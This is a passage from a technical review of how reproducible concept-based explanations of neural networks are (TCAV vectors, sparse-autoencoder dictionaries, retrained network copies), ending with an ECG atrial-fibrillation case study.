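Pooled vectors become only slightly more consistent beyond 60 images, so 60 is a reasonable minimum for them. That minimum does not make full vectors repeatable. Full vectors would need about 1,000 images to become as consistent as pooled vectors are with 80.

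### How far the numbers generalise

The experiment covers only three concepts for each type of network. The detector images are also unusually simple, with up to five patches from a stock of 100 placed on random noise. Heads and torsos are easier to separate in these images than in photographs, where they are normally attached. The same patch can also appear in both training and test images and raise the F1 score. The detectors' F1 scores are therefore probably higher than they would be on real photographs, but the effect of real photographs on consistency is harder to predict.

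Mikriukov and colleagues say that the 15 runs had different initialisation parameters, but do not say whether they also drew a new split into 80 training and 20 test images for each run. If the split stayed the same, the measured variation comes only from the fitting program, and drawing new images would add to it. If the split changed, any two runs still shared about 64 of their 80 training images.

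This overlap makes the runs look more alike than runs on independent samples would. For a difference-of-means vector, drawing 80 images from a fixed pool of 100 gives only about a fifth of the variance of drawing 80 fresh images. If the same ratio held for the linear classifiers in this experiment and all the variation came from the split, a consistency of 0.955 would fall to about 0.81 with fresh images. The reference examples also keep the variation low, because they are a fixed set of zigzags and dots. Most analysts use random photographs, which differ more from one draw to the next.

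The product can also hide which factor is low. Pooled vectors in the first ResNet50 layer and full vectors in the last Faster R-CNN layer both have a stability of 0.647. The ResNet50 vectors barely change between runs (consistency 0.969) but separate the concept poorly (F1 0.668). The Faster R-CNN vectors separate it well (F1 0.941), but their direction varies more between runs (consistency 0.688). An analyst should try another layer for ResNet50, and pooling or more images for Faster R-CNN. Reporting both factors next to the product shows which one is low.

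All six network designs date from 2015 to 2020, and the experiment used only one trained copy of each. Wenkmann and Garreau's 2026 measurements are total variances rather than cosines, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

### Different image collections can give almost unrelated vectors

In all 15 runs, the images for a concept came from the same pool of 100. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested the effect of changing the whole collection. They used logistic regression to fit vectors for 32 concepts at the penultimate layer of a single ResNet18 network that recognises 365 types of scene. They fitted a vector for each concept once on ADE20k and once on Pascal, labelled collections of 19,733 and 10,103 images, using 60% of each for training.

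The average cosine between the two vectors for a concept was 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees. (The main text gives the average as 0.078, but that is the median of the 32 published values.) The most similar pair, for "ceiling", had a cosine of 0.267, or about 75 degrees. This layer has 512 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size have a cosine within about 0.09 of zero in 95% of cases. The cosines for 18 of the 32 concepts fall in that range.

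Nevertheless, each vector worked well on held-out images from its own collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher output to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it. For "sofa", the AUC was 95.9% on ADE20k and 91.2% on Pascal, but the cosine between the two vectors was −0.009.

A probable cause is that the same label goes with different scenes in the two collections. Pascal images labelled "bedroom" tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show whole rooms. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. The labels of single channels also depended on the collection. When Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 channels after the concepts that activated them most, about half got very different names with the two collections. One channel was labelled "pool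 table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

Some of the difference between the vectors must be ordinary extraction variation. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared one vector per collection, tuning the penalty on the vector's length separately for each fit, and did not report how closely two fits on separate samples from the same collection agree. A concept that appears in 1% of the images has only about 60 examples in the Pascal training set, so its vector could be quite noisy. But noise alone is unlikely to reduce the average cosine to 0.087, because the pooled vectors of Mikriukov and colleagues had cosines of around 0.9 with 80 examples per concept. Comparing fits on separate samples within each collection would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of collection.

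### Different layers can give contradictory scores

A cosine cannot compare vectors from different layers, because their entries refer to different channels. Nicolson and colleagues instead asked whether moving along a vector $v_1$ in one layer can have the same effect as moving along a vector $v_2$ in a later layer. If $f$ is the part of the network between the two layers, this requires

$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2\quad\text{for all activations } a.$$

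Most convolutional networks replace negative numbers with zero at some steps, which breaks the equality. If $v_1$ adds 1 to a channel, a value of 3 becomes 4 and the output rises by 1. But a value of −3 becomes −2 and the output stays at 0, so no fixed $v_2$ can match both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equality can hold only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats at intervals of $v_1$, which is very unlikely in a trained network. They also searched for the best possible $v_2$ for "striped" in ResNet-50, and an error remained.

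The two vectors therefore test different versions of the concept, and their TCAV scores can disagree. Nicolson and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing each TCAV score with the average score of vectors fitted to random images. If $p$ is the share of layers in which the concept's score is higher than this average, their layer consistency score is

$$|2(p-0.5)|.$$

The score is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they are evenly split. For ResNet-50, with 16 concepts and 6 classes, the mean was 0.868, so on average about 93% of the layers agreed. However, 14% of the scores were 0.5 or lower, and in those cases at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. For a small network trained on Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, the mean was 0.841 and 23% of the scores were 0.5 or lower.

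These contradictions occurred even when the classifiers separated the concepts well. In the Elements network, the concept "cross" appeared to push predictions towards the class "solid red squares" in one layer and away from it in the next, although the concept classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested. In a network that detects melanoma, the concept "ruler" (some photographs of skin lesions include one) appeared to make a malignant prediction more likely in one layer and less likely in another. The accuracies of the two classifiers differed by less than one percentage point, so someone who tested only one of these layers could report either result with equal confidence.

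### Reference images and backgrounds

The melanoma network also shows how much the reference images matter. Nicolson and colleagues had 70 images for each medical concept and fitted 30 vectors per concept. With random reference images, the classifiers were only 50–65% accurate (guessing would give 50%). With images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the vectors became harder to interpret. The vector for "regular vascular structures" was then most similar to the vector for its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", with a cosine of 0.11. Its cosine with every other concept's vector was zero or negative.

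Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because the two concepts shared reference images. It could happen because difference of means subtracts the same reference mean from each concept's mean, so the two vectors have a component in common whatever the concepts are. The pattern disappeared when they used random reference images. They concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts.

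Changing the backgrounds has a similar effect, even if the objects stay the same. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* describes a test in which researchers cut objects out of labelled images and pasted them onto photographs of other scenes, patchworks of such photographs, or computer-generated scenes. They then fitted new Net2Vec-type vectors on seven networks, including some transformers. The vectors differed clearly from those fitted on the original images, and between types of background. The study compares the cosine similarities between these vectors with 1, the similarity of any vector to itself. The cosine between two runs on the same images would be a better baseline, because some of the difference is probably extraction variation.

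The same study tested how well vectors fitted on the original images located objects on new backgrounds. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over the seven networks. Compared with a random mix of backgrounds, the score for bicycles was 35% lower in engine rooms and 18% higher in open landscapes. For potted plants, it was 16.5% lower in front of gardens, where other plants surround them. On roads, the backgrounds that matter most for driving, the score changed less for the wild animals tested, falling 0.9% for the red fox and rising 0.7% for the wild boar, but it fell 9.7% for street signs.

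## Do concepts found without labels come back in a second run?

The concept vectors described so far all started with a person choosing a concept and collecting images of it. Other methods search a layer's activations for recurring directions, which people then name by looking at the images that activate them most. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) used such a search to find a direction that responds to barbers but not to their customers, a concept few people would have thought to test. However, a second run of the search may return different concepts, whereas repeated fits to labelled examples at least target the same one. In one of the paper's comparisons, the second most important concept for the class "rabbit" in one run had no counterpart in another run on the same network.

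### Splitting activations into directions and amounts

Put the activations into a table $A$ with one row for each image, or for each position in each image, and one column for each channel. The methods look for two other tables whose product is close to $A$:

$$A\approx ZD.$$

Each row of the dictionary $D$ is a direction that may stand for a concept. Each row of $Z$ holds the codes for one image, which are how much of each direction to add to get the image's activations. If the dictionary contains the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), an image with activations (4, 5) has codes 1 and 2, because 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 2) = (4, 5).

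Fel and colleagues compare the main methods in this form. The methods differ in the restrictions they place on the two tables. ACE, ICE and CRAFT are published tools for finding concepts in image networks.

| Method | Restriction |
|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | Each image uses exactly one direction, the mean of the group it belongs to |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | All directions are at right angles to one another |
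| Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | Neither table contains negative numbers |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A small network computes the codes, and only a few are above zero for any one input |

Fel and colleagues list ICE under PCA, but it fits better under NMF because the title of the paper that introduced it includes "non-negative concept activation vectors".

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the codes from the activations in one step, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest codes for each input and sets the others to zero. SAEs usually have more directions than the layer has channels. Fel and colleagues used five times as many in most of their experiments.

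### Why two good dictionaries can differ

The order of the directions is arbitrary. If we swap two rows of $D$ and the corresponding columns of $Z$, the product $ZD$ stays the same, so the same concept can have a different index in each run.

The directions can also differ without loss of accuracy. Suppose three images have activations (4, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 5). The directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) reconstruct all three exactly, but so do (1, 0) and (0, 1), and neither dictionary needs a negative number. Each direction in one dictionary is about 27 degrees from the nearest direction in the other. Preferring few active codes can help to choose between dictionaries, since (4, 2) needs only one direction from the first but two from the second, but it does not always give a single answer. *PhysSAE* (2026), a paper on networks that solve physics equations, points out that infinitely many dictionaries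 with more directions than channels can reach the same reconstruction and sparsity.

Concepts that always occur together cause another ambiguity. If every striped animal in the data stands on grass, one direction for "stripes on grass" reconstructs the images just as well as separate directions for stripes and grass would, and needs fewer codes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate such features.

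An SAE's loss, unlike that of penalised logistic regression, has many local minima, so the seed influences which of the possible dictionaries a run finds. The k-means loss also has many local minima, as von Luxburg (2009) explains in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*. PCA, by contrast, returns the same directions from the same data, apart from their signs, unless two directions account for equal variance. But nothing guarantees that a network stores stripes and grass at right angles, so a repeatable PCA direction may still mix the two.

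### Matching the directions of two runs

Because the order is arbitrary, we have to pair the directions before comparing them. Let both dictionaries have $k$ directions of length 1, written $d_1,\dots,d_k$ and $d'_1,\dots,d'_k$. The stability score of Fel and colleagues is the mean cosine under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$:

$$\text{score}(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\;\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}.$$

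This is a different quantity from the product of separability and consistency in the previous section. (Their definition also allows the pairing to reverse the sign of a direction, which makes no difference in the example below.)

Suppose the first run returns "stripes" (1, 0, 0), "grass" (0, 1, 0) and "sky" (0, 0, 1), and the second run returns three unnamed directions, $p$, $q$ and $r$. The table gives the cosine for every pair.

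| First run | $p$ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) | $q$ = (1, 0, 0) | $r$ = (0, 0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sky | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |

Comparing the directions in their stored order gives a mean of (0 + 0 − 0.6)/3 = −0.2. Of the six possible pairings, the best matches stripes with $q$, grass with $r$ and sky with $p$, which gives (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.87. With thousands of directions there are too many pairings to try, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

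### Does a score of 0.5 mean that half the concepts survive?

Fel and colleagues trained each dictionary four times on the same activations, changing only the seed. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, the score was about 0.5. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information across them instead of sliding filters over the image as a convolutional network does. In separate tests, they changed 5% or 10% of the data and saw a similar trend, but they give no figures.

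They suggest, "as a first approximation", that half the concepts remain in a second run while the other half are new and orthogonal to the old ones. An average cannot show this, because it is 0.5 both when half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the rest have 0, and when every pair has a cosine of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees). An analyst could rely on half of the concepts in the first case but on none in the second.

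Directions vary in how closely they come back in a second run. A detailed comparison with 2,000 directions gave a TopK score of 0.542. The closest pair across runs had a cosine of 0.993, so at least one direction came back almost unchanged. Even the rabbit concept said to have "no counterpart" had a cosine of 0.58 with a direction in the other run, which is far from orthogonal. Unrelated dictionaries also score above zero, because the matching picks the best pairs from many candidates. Two sets of 2,000 random directions in the 768 dimensions of this DINOv2 layer would score about 0.12. If the directions that came back had an average cosine of 0.9 and the others 0.3, a score of 0.542 would mean that about 40% came back.

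Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and compared individual pairs of directions. Both SAEs had 32,768 directions and saw the same text in the same order, but started from different weights. The cosines between matched directions formed two groups, one high and one low. Paulo and Belrose counted a direction as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times. By this rule, 42% of the directions were shared, compared with 30% in a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 directions.

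Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, another language model, and measured how often each direction reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%, but most directions came back in almost every run and a smaller group came back in almost none. This average is higher than the 42% on Pythia partly because the studies used different networks and dictionary sizes, and partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions.

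Results from language models fit fairly well with the idea that some concepts survive a second run and others do not, although the share that survives varies widely. We can't tell whether DINOv2 fits this idea without the individual cosines. Two later papers report more than the mean. *PhysSAE* describes a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 as low consistency, and also gives the share of pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds the share of directions that have a partner with a cosine above 0.7, and a stricter count that requires the encoder and decoder to agree.

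### Building directions from real activations

Nothing in an ordinary SAE keeps its directions close to activations that real images produce. Fel and colleagues see this freedom as a cause of the instability. In their archetypal SAE, each direction has to be a weighted average of real activations:

$$D=WA,\qquad W_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j W_{ij}=1.$$

For example, three images with activations (4, 5), (6, 3) and (0, 2) and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give the direction (3.5, 3.75). Whatever the weights are, the direction lies inside the triangle whose corners are the three activations. If no activation is negative, no direction in the dictionary can have a negative entry, so none can raise a stripes channel and lower a grass channel.

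The full method also requires too much computation, because DINOv2 produces over 250 million patch activations from the training images. Fel and colleagues therefore used k-means to reduce these to 32,000 group means, called centroids, and built the directions from them. Averages lie closer to the middle of the data than the most extreme activations do, which restricts the dictionary further. The relaxed archetypal SAE loosens this restriction by adding a small correction, of length at most $\delta$, to each direction. The table shows the results on DINOv2. The two variants of NMF also accept negative activations.

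| Method | Variance reconstructed | Score between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| SAE with a penalty on the size of the codes | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The relaxed version is as repeatable as NMF and almost as accurate as the TopK SAE. However, about 2% of its directions were never active, compared with none for the TopK SAE. Its two most similar directions were also near duplicates, with a cosine of 0.973, compared with 0.728 for the TopK SAE's most similar pair.

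Fel and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be. For two runs on the same data, the limit is $2\sqrt k\,\lVert A\rVert$, where $\lVert A\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of all squared activations. This limit does not explain the high score, because any two sets of $k$ weighted averages satisfy it, however different they are.

### A shared starting point

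The gain may come from how the runs were initialised. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that every archetypal run starts with the same centroids and sets each direction equal to one of them. The distance between two dictionaries is therefore zero before training. The ordinary SAEs start from different random directions and must converge to reach the same agreement.

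They tested this on Pythia 160M by tracking the mean distance (1 minus the cosine) from each direction in one run to the nearest direction in the other. The distance between two archetypal SAEs with the shared start stayed at zero throughout. Without the shared start, the archetypal restriction made the runs agree less. When the archetypal SAEs started from different random weights, the distance fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

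Brzozowski and Chung also question the use of cosines here. If all activations share a large average component, directions built from them point partly the same way, whatever concepts they stand for. The mean cosine between two DINOv2 centroids was 0.298 before they subtracted the average and practically zero afterwards. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. An offset of about 0.3 is too small to produce a score of 0.927 by itself, so the shared start is the more serious objection.

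Starting every run from the same centroids is still useful to a team that wants the same list of concepts each time it repeats an analysis, though fixing the seed of an ordinary SAE would do the same. Agreement between runs that share a starting point does not show that the data led them to the same concepts. A fairer test would compute new centroids for every run, using different k-means seeds or different samples of images.

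Fel and colleagues give exact scores only for DINOv2, so none of them describes a convolutional network. They did test two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet50, but there they measured how closely the dictionary's directions match those the network uses for its classes. For each class, they took the last layer's weights for that class and found the most similar direction in the dictionary. With 32,000 directions, the average similarity on ConvNeXt was 0.17 for the TopK SAE and 0.56 for the relaxed version with $\delta=1$. On ResNet50 it was 0.31 and 0.62. With only 512 directions on ConvNeXt, though, the same relaxed version scored lower than the TopK SAE (0.12 against 0.17). These results suggest that large archetypal dictionaries contain directions that matter to a convolutional network, but they don't show that a second run would find the same directions.

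### Artefacts, or samples from a larger set?

A direction that appears in only one run may be an accident of training. An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, who switched off directions in their GPT-2 dictionaries, supports this view. Unstable directions are active less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), so the researchers switched off four times as many of them to compensate. Reconstruction and next-word prediction still worsened much less than when they switched off stable directions.

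The encoder weights that detect a feature should roughly agree with the decoder direction that represents it, but in many SAEs the two are almost at right angles for a sizeable group of features. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, found that these features were less likely to reappear in another SAE (the correlation was 0.65). When they forced the encoder and decoder weights to agree, dictionaries from different seeds became more similar, which suggests that ordinary training causes part of the instability.

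The other view is that the network contains more real features than one dictionary can hold, and each run finds some of them. Paulo and Belrose found that many directions without a good match in the other run were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted well where it would be active, yet its match in the other run had a cosine of only 0.10. If this view is right, a concept's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the network does not represent it. However, interpretability is not proof that a feature is real, because Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights also produced features with plausible explanations.

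If each run draws its features independently from one larger set, the chances of being drawn must be very unequal, with some features found in almost every run and many others rarely found in any one run. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the directions appeared in only one. If the chances were equal, that figure would be about 1%, because two runs share 42% of their directions, so a direction found in one run would be missing from the other eight with probability 0.58⁸.

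Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a reason why some concepts might come back in a second run while others don't. They assume that a network builds its activations from a fixed set of features, with only a few active at a time, and prove that under certain conditions a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common features. The rest of the dictionary could then vary between runs. In tests on two networks that represent texts, about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of size 4,096 also appeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 directions. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched. These tests changed the dictionary size or the data, so they support the theory without directly explaining differences between seeds.

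Some directions may be unstable because different runs represent the same features along different axes. In the worked example, grass and sky each had a best cosine of only 0.8 because the second run's directions, $p$ and $r$, lie in the same plane as grass and sky but point in different directions. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable directions in GPT-2 rarely came back individually, but together covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. In artificial data with known features, their SAEs also recovered the region that contained the features without recovering each feature separately. An analyst could then trust a claim about the whole group of directions, but not the name given to any one of them.

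On images, two SAE runs can also differ in how they divide a concept across patches. An object usually covers many neighbouring patches, but an ordinary SAE treats each patch as independent. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, show that DINOv2 dictionaries often split one concept, such as grass, across several directions, each covering only some of the patches. If two runs split the grass differently, one-to-one matching gives a low score even though both dictionaries cover all of it. Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, rewards similar codes in neighbouring patches. It recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data and gave more coherent regions on DINOv2, but reconstructed fine detail less accurately. The usual SAE for a convolutional network also treats each grid position separately, so it could split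 concepts in the same way.

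## What happens when the network is retrained from new random weights?

Retraining a network can move a concept to different channels, so the cosine similarity between vectors from two trained copies can't show whether the copies represent "stripes" similarly. Other comparisons can, and they show that copies with the same architecture often encode similar concepts, but that a concept can count towards a class in one copy and against it in another.

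### Why raw cosine similarity fails

In an invented network with two hidden units (a unit is a channel, or a single neuron in a layer without a grid), unit 1 responds to stripes, unit 2 responds to grass, and the zebra score is 2 × unit 1 − unit 2. The concept vector for "stripes" is (1, 0) and the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1), so the concept sensitivity is 2. If we swap the two units, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, every image keeps the same zebra score. But the concept vector is now (0, 1), and its cosine with the old vector is 0.

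*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) traces this symmetry to the network's design and the way its starting weights are drawn, both of which treat all units in a layer alike. The channels in a 512-channel layer can be ordered in more than $10^{1166}$ ways.

Concept sensitivity does not have this problem. In the example, the gradient becomes (−1, 2) after the swap, so the sensitivity is still 2. In general, if the matrix $P$ reorders the units, it reorders the gradient and the concept vector in the same way, and

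$$(P\,\nabla h)\cdot(P\,v)=\nabla h\cdot v .$$

The same equation holds if $P$ is a rotation of the activation space. Labels for single channels are much more fragile. *Network Dissection* (2017) labels a channel by comparing the image areas where it is active with areas that people have marked as showing a concept. Randomly rotating the last convolutional layer of AlexNet cut by 80% the number of distinct concepts that had a matching channel, even though the network would classify every image as before if its next layer reversed the rotation. This is a good reason to compare networks by concept vectors rather than single channels.

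A change in scale can reverse even the sign of concept sensitivity. Many convolutional networks replace negative numbers with zero, so we can halve a unit's activations and double its outgoing weights without changing any class score. This halves the unit's entry in a difference-of-means vector and doubles its entry in the gradient, so their product stays the same. If the vector comes from a classifier, however, the unit's weight has to double to keep the classifier's outputs the same. Suppose logistic regression without a penalty gives the vector (1, 1) and the gradient is (1, −2), so the sensitivity is −1. After we halve the activations of unit 1, the vector is (2, 1), the gradient is (2, −2), and the sensitivity is +2. The concept therefore appears to have opposite effects in two networks that classify every image identically.

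An analyst can remove this problem by rescaling every unit's activations to the same spread before fitting the classifier, then computing the gradient with respect to the rescaled activations. It is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Li and colleagues found that units which detect similar patterns in different copies mostly have similar activation statistics.

### Matching units across copies

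Li and colleagues trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, which differed only in their random initialisation. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers matched each unit in one copy to the unit in the same layer of another copy whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over the same images.

They also tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of the other copy's units, with a penalty that favours using few of them. Under the heaviest penalty, the prediction error was about 0.5 in every layer. The table gives the lowest error they reached with any penalty.

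| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 correlation | Lowest prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.162 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.337 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.383 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.423 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.436 |

Concept vectors usually come from middle and late layers, where few units have a close match in a retrained copy of the network. The other copy may still hold the same information. Li and colleagues suggest that one copy might use six units for human faces where another uses five, which leaves one unit unmatched even though both represent faces. In the first layer, a weighted sum of about five units in one copy predicted a typical unit in the other fairly well. In layers 3 to 5, the prediction was poor even without a sparsity penalty, and the researchers could not tell whether the copies really differed or the fitting had failed.

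*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) calls this probably the first direct test of whether separately trained networks learn the same representations. It also cites a later test on five copies of the language model GPT-2, in which only 1–5% of neurons counted as universal.

*Network Dissection* also compares a baseline AlexNet, trained to recognise scenes, with three copies trained from new random weights. All three copies reached about 50.0% accuracy, with similar numbers of concept detectors and of distinct concepts detected. The comparison covers only these counts, so it doesn't show whether the copies detected the same concepts.

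Layer averages can hide differences in the same way. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, trained 30 copies of a small convolutional network on images of digits and another 30 on small photographs, and did this for rotated, rescaled and shifted images. For each activation they computed

$$\text{normalised variance}=\frac{\text{variance across transformed versions of one image}}{\text{variance across different images}},$$

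which is low if the activation hardly reacts to the transformation. The average for each layer was almost the same in all 30 copies. Quiroga and colleagues supported this with a statistical test but read its p-values the wrong way round, taking high values as evidence of a difference, so the plotted averages are better evidence. They did not compare single units, whose function changes from copy to copy, and they did not fit concept vectors. A stable layer average is compatible with large changes in both.

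### Untrained networks already resemble one another

Quiroga and colleagues also found nearly equal layer averages across 30 untrained networks. Agreement between trained copies can therefore come from the network's design and the images rather than from what the copies learned.

*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports the same effect for a different measure, the share of an image's nearest neighbours in activation space that two networks have in common. This overlap was 0.72 to 0.89 for two untrained vision networks of the same design with different seeds, but only 0.09 to 0.28 between trained and untrained networks. The overlap between untrained networks is probably high because random filters roughly preserve which images resemble each other, so two similar photographs stay close together in both networks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026)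 also found that untrained networks shared dimensions with one another far above chance, although these dimensions differed strongly from those of trained networks.

An overlap of 0.8 between two trained copies of the network may be no higher than the overlap before training. Reporting the overlap between untrained copies as well would show how much of the agreement comes from training.

### Predicting one network's concepts from another's activations

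Concepts found without labels can be compared across networks too, even if no units match. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, first apply CRAFT, one of the dictionary methods from the previous section, to patches of images from one class. This gives ten concepts for the first network and their codes for each patch. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the codes from the second network's activations on the same patches:

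$$\hat z_1=A_2w,\qquad \text{similarity}=\operatorname{corr}(\hat z_1,\,z_1).$$

Here $z_1$ holds the first network's codes for one concept, $A_2$ holds the second network's activations, and the correlation is measured on new images. The order of the second network's channels does not matter, because the regression fits a separate weight for each channel. The method also needs no dictionary for the second network, which avoids some of the variation that appears when dictionary learning is repeated on a fixed network.

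Kondapaneni and colleagues tested the method by training two ResNet-18 networks to recognise bird species, with a small pink square added to some of the photographs. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of the common eider, a sea duck, so it helped to identify the species. For the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it did not help. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy. The second network's activations predicted the first network's concepts for black-and-white plumage and for water well, but not its "pink square" concept, for which the similarity was about 0. The method can therefore find a real difference between two equally accurate networks.

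The two ResNet-18 networks had highly similar concepts when they differed only in their seeds, although this result is plotted without an average. Leaving 169 classes of waterbirds out of the training data made the concepts only slightly less similar. Adding photographs of cars made them much less similar, and starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had the largest effect.

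Exact averages are available for two vision transformers, DINO and MAE, which were pretrained on unlabelled images by different methods. Kondapaneni and colleagues then fine-tuned both on the bird photographs. The average similarity was about 0.89 between two DINO networks fine-tuned with different seeds, and about 0.80 between a DINO network and an MAE network, with either seed. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in a typical concept's codes that the regression explains, which is roughly 79% for the two DINO networks and 64% for DINO and MAE.

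The value of 0.89 probably overstates how similar two copies would be if both were trained from scratch, because the two DINO copies began fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights and so shared most of their training. They are also transformers, so the figure doesn't describe a convolutional network. Still, it is useful to compare the effect of the seed with that of another change. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) does this for convolutional networks, using two ImageNet networks with different random initialisations as the reference for comparing networks trained on different data.

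Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so each channel can be compared directly with the channel it developed from. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet objects and then fine-tuned to recognise scenes. Only 139 of the 256 channels in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. One channel changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Fine-tuning for the same task with a new seed will probably change less than this, but an analyst should still fit a new concept vector after any fine-tuning.

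High similarity shows that the second network carries the information, but not whether it uses it. Kondapaneni and colleagues partly address this gap by replacing one concept's codes in the first network with codes predicted from the second, then checking whether the first network's class probabilities change. Poorly predicted codes changed these probabilities when the concept was important and made no difference when it was unimportant. The test shows whether a difference between the two networks matters to the first network's decisions, but not whether the second network relies on the concept or whether the concept raises or lowers its class score.

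### A heart-rhythm detector trained five times

The TCAV score can be used to compare the direction of a concept's effect across copies. *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, 2026) did this for a small convolutional network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). The data were 84 recordings, each about a day long, cut into 10-second windows. The network had an AUC of 0.976 on patients not included in the training data.

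The study used three concepts, which Jennah and colleagues defined from the labels in the database:

- irregular timing, meaning that the gaps between heartbeats vary
- ectopic beats, which are abnormal extra beats
- distance to a rhythm change, the time between the window and the nearest switch from one rhythm to another

They tested each of the three concepts at three depths of the network. For each of these nine combinations, they fitted 200 concept vectors by logistic regression, each on a new random sample of up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without it. They fitted another 200 vectors to samples with random labels and tested whether the TCAV scores of the two groups differed. A plus sign below means that the concept's vectors scored higher than the random ones, so the concept appears to favour a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation.

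Irregular timing is much more common in windows with atrial fibrillation, so a vector for it could simply separate windows with the condition from windows without it. Jennah and colleagues therefore refitted all the vectors using only windows without atrial fibrillation. This changed three of the nine results in the original network: one reversed, one lost significance and one gained it.

They then trained four more copies of the network with new seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the training data. They repeated the analysis on windows without atrial fibrillation. The table gives the result for each copy. Signs in brackets were not statistically significant.

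| Concept | Depth | Seed 42 (reference) | Seed 123 | Seed 7 | Seed 999 | Seed 2024 | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | + | + | + | + | Replicates |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | − | + | + | (+) | Reversal |
| Irregular timing | Final | + | (−) | + | (−) | + | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | Early | + | + | + | + | + | Replicates |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | − | − | + | + | + | Reversal |
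| Ectopic beats | Final | + | (−) | + | + | + | Inconclusive |
| Distance to rhythm change | Early | + | − | − | − | + | Reversal |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | (−) | − | − | − | − | Replicates |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | − | (+) | − | + | + | Reversal |

By Jennah and colleagues' rule, a combination replicates only if all five copies give a significant result in the same direction. Two combinations met this rule, four reversed and three were inconclusive. Jennah and colleagues report three replications and two inconclusive results because they count distance to a rhythm change at the middle depth as a replication, although the reference copy's result was not significant.

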